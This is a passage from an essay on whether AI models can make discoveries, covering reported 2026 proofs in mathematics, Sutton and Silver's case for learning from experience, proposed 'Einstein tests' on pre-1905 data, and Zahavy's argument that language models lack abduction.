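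Most experts already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a result on matrix multiplication is better evidence that models do more than predict expert opinion. Multiplying two tables of numbers with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps by the school method. Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, and researchers have since tried to find the lowest possible power of n, known as ω. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work of the best method by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method and 4 if ω were 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls often hearing colleagues express extreme confidence that ω was 2, which is what a system that only predicted expert opinion would have said.

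Models have also invented mathematical objects. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for most of her career. In messages that her husband, Aaronson (2026), published on *Shtetl-Optimized*, she wrote that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code".

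She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI. Experts had the same trouble with Alpöge's outline of the Riemann proof, and one told Quanta that they took it seriously only because of the Lean code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will need years to distil its ideas. A proof in Lean can convince people that a theorem is true without teaching them why, so these models still pass on their discoveries less well than a good human teacher.

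### Mathematics and the rest of the world

Sutton had told Patel that mathematics is different because it doesn't require learning how the physical world behaves. He made this distinction before the 2026 results, so he didn't invent it to explain them away.

Formal mathematics does have much in common with Go.

| | Go | Formal mathematics | Developing a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Complete and known | Complete and known | Partly unknown |
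| How a learner finds out whether it succeeded | The game has a winner | A program checks the proof | Trials, which take years |
| Cost of a failed attempt | A little computing | A little computing | Time, money and possibly patients' health |

Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials take time, and suggest that such delays may slow AI's self-improvement. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Kai Williams (2026) takes seriously the possibility that AI models' intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, in which case the models might struggle to plan a wedding.

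The results still count against Sutton's view that starting from human knowledge is a mistake. Learning from scratch should do well in mathematics, because a learner can check an unlimited number of proofs. Yet language models that had read mathematicians' work proved the famous theorems before any program that learned from scratch. One reason may be that the rules of Go define winning, but the axioms of mathematics don't specify which theorems are worth proving. A program could derive true statements forever without producing one that interests anyone. People chose the problems that the models solved, and had spent decades working out which other results would help solve them.

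This shows that learning from people doesn't limit a learner to what those people know, at least in a field where the learner can check its own work. It doesn't prove the machine claim, because a machine might learn mathematics from the axioms alone and choose good problems by itself. It also provides little evidence about the sufficiency claim, since the developers of leading models add reinforcement learning to what the models learn from text.

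### Bets on learning without human data

Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that the company's first funding round was about $1 billion, the largest seed round a European startup has ever raised. Oak Lab is also betting on learning without human data.

In 2025 Sutton presented a design for a learner of this kind, called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The agent picks out interesting features of its experience, sets itself the task of bringing each one about, and learns a policy for doing so. It then learns to predict the results of following that policy and uses the predictions to plan. For instance, a baby that notices the sound of a rattle might learn how to make the sound, and later shake the rattle to get its mother's attention. The agent would set its own goals, whereas people set the goals for the models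 that proved theorems. But it would have to keep learning for its whole life without losing old skills, which is still hard for neural networks because of catastrophic forgetting.

The funding shows that investors trust Silver's record, but the evidence for learning without human data still comes mainly from systems that had a simulator and a clear reward. Silver and Sutton's examples include backgammon, poker, StarCraft and the cooling of data centres. To go further, a company needs either a simulator of much more of the world or an agent that can learn safely in the real world.

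### Models that have read only old books

Silver and Sutton imagine training an agent on the thinking of an earlier age. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. In their view, people got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses and testing them against the world, so an agent that can't do this will only repeat what people already believe.

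*The Einstein test* describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to train a model only on knowledge from before 1905, give it the puzzling experimental results of the time, and see whether it can come up with special relativity. Hassabis said in May that current systems "clearly can't". Special relativity is a good choice because Einstein worked from what other physicists had published and ran no experiments of his own for it, so a model that could only read would not be at an obvious disadvantage.

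A hobbyist has tried a version of the test. Some of the model's answers resembled relativity, but it also explained particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers". This is weak evidence for either side. Someone who already knows the theory and reads enough of a model's answers will probably find a few that sound like it. If one answer in 200 sounds like relativity by luck, 1,000 answers will contain about five that do.

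Failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1905 than a modern model trains on, and small models are worse at learning in general. Success could come from a leak, such as a modern footnote in a scanned book, or from a hint in the question. An experimenter who asks what follows if light always travels at the same speed has supplied one of Einstein's two assumptions. A fairer test would include puzzling results that turned out to be mistakes. The experimenter should also explain relativity to the model afterwards, to check whether it can understand the theory.

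*A Thought‑Experiment Challenge*, by AI Explorer, describes a test by Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The test asks a model trained on physics up to 1911 to work out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the sun bends passing starlight by about 0.83 seconds of arc, and in 1915 he corrected this to about 1.7. A model that has found the new theory will give 1.7 instead of repeating the 1911 figure from its sources.

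### Whether language models can make a leap

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind uses general relativity to argue that language models can't make discoveries of this kind. He starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. A scientist jumps by intuition from experience to a set of axioms, then deduces consequences from them. Zahavy grants that models are good at finding patterns in data and are quickly learning to deduce. But he argues that they lack *abduction*, the ability to come up with a new hypothesis that would explain an observation.

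His target is the idea that creativity is a form of data compression. On this idea, the best theory T for some data D is the one that makes the total description shortest:

L(T) + L(D | T)

L(T) is the length of the theory, and L(D | T) is the length of whatever the theory leaves unexplained. A richer theory is worth having if it shortens L(D | T) by more than it lengthens L(T).

Zahavy objects that this fails when there is little data. In 1915 the main known fact that general relativity explained and Newton's theory did not was a tiny drift of 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's orbit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new theory takes 1,000 more bits to write down than Newton's and saves 50 bits by explaining the drift. A learner that only compresses data would keep Newton's theory and treat Mercury as an exception. Einstein's reason to look for a new theory was instead that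 a person falling freely doesn't feel their own weight. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* sums up Zahavy's conclusion in its title.

The objection is a good one against pure compression, but language models also learn from rewards and can test their guesses. GPT-6 Astra inferred the hidden rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by acting and observing the results, which is abduction on a small scale. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) tested whether models can infer the hidden hypothesis behind observed behaviour, and its title suggests a much less favourable answer. The strange code in the Unique Games proof shows that a model can invent something that the people it learned from had not thought of. But a mathematical invention only has to be consistent and useful, while a theory of gravity also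 has to be true of the world.

Einstein's own jump to general relativity depended partly on what others told him. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, but Einstein did not know how to use it until 1912, when he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help with the mathematics. Einstein had the idea that gravity might be geometry, but he needed Riemann's work and Grossmann's explanation of it to turn that idea into a theory.
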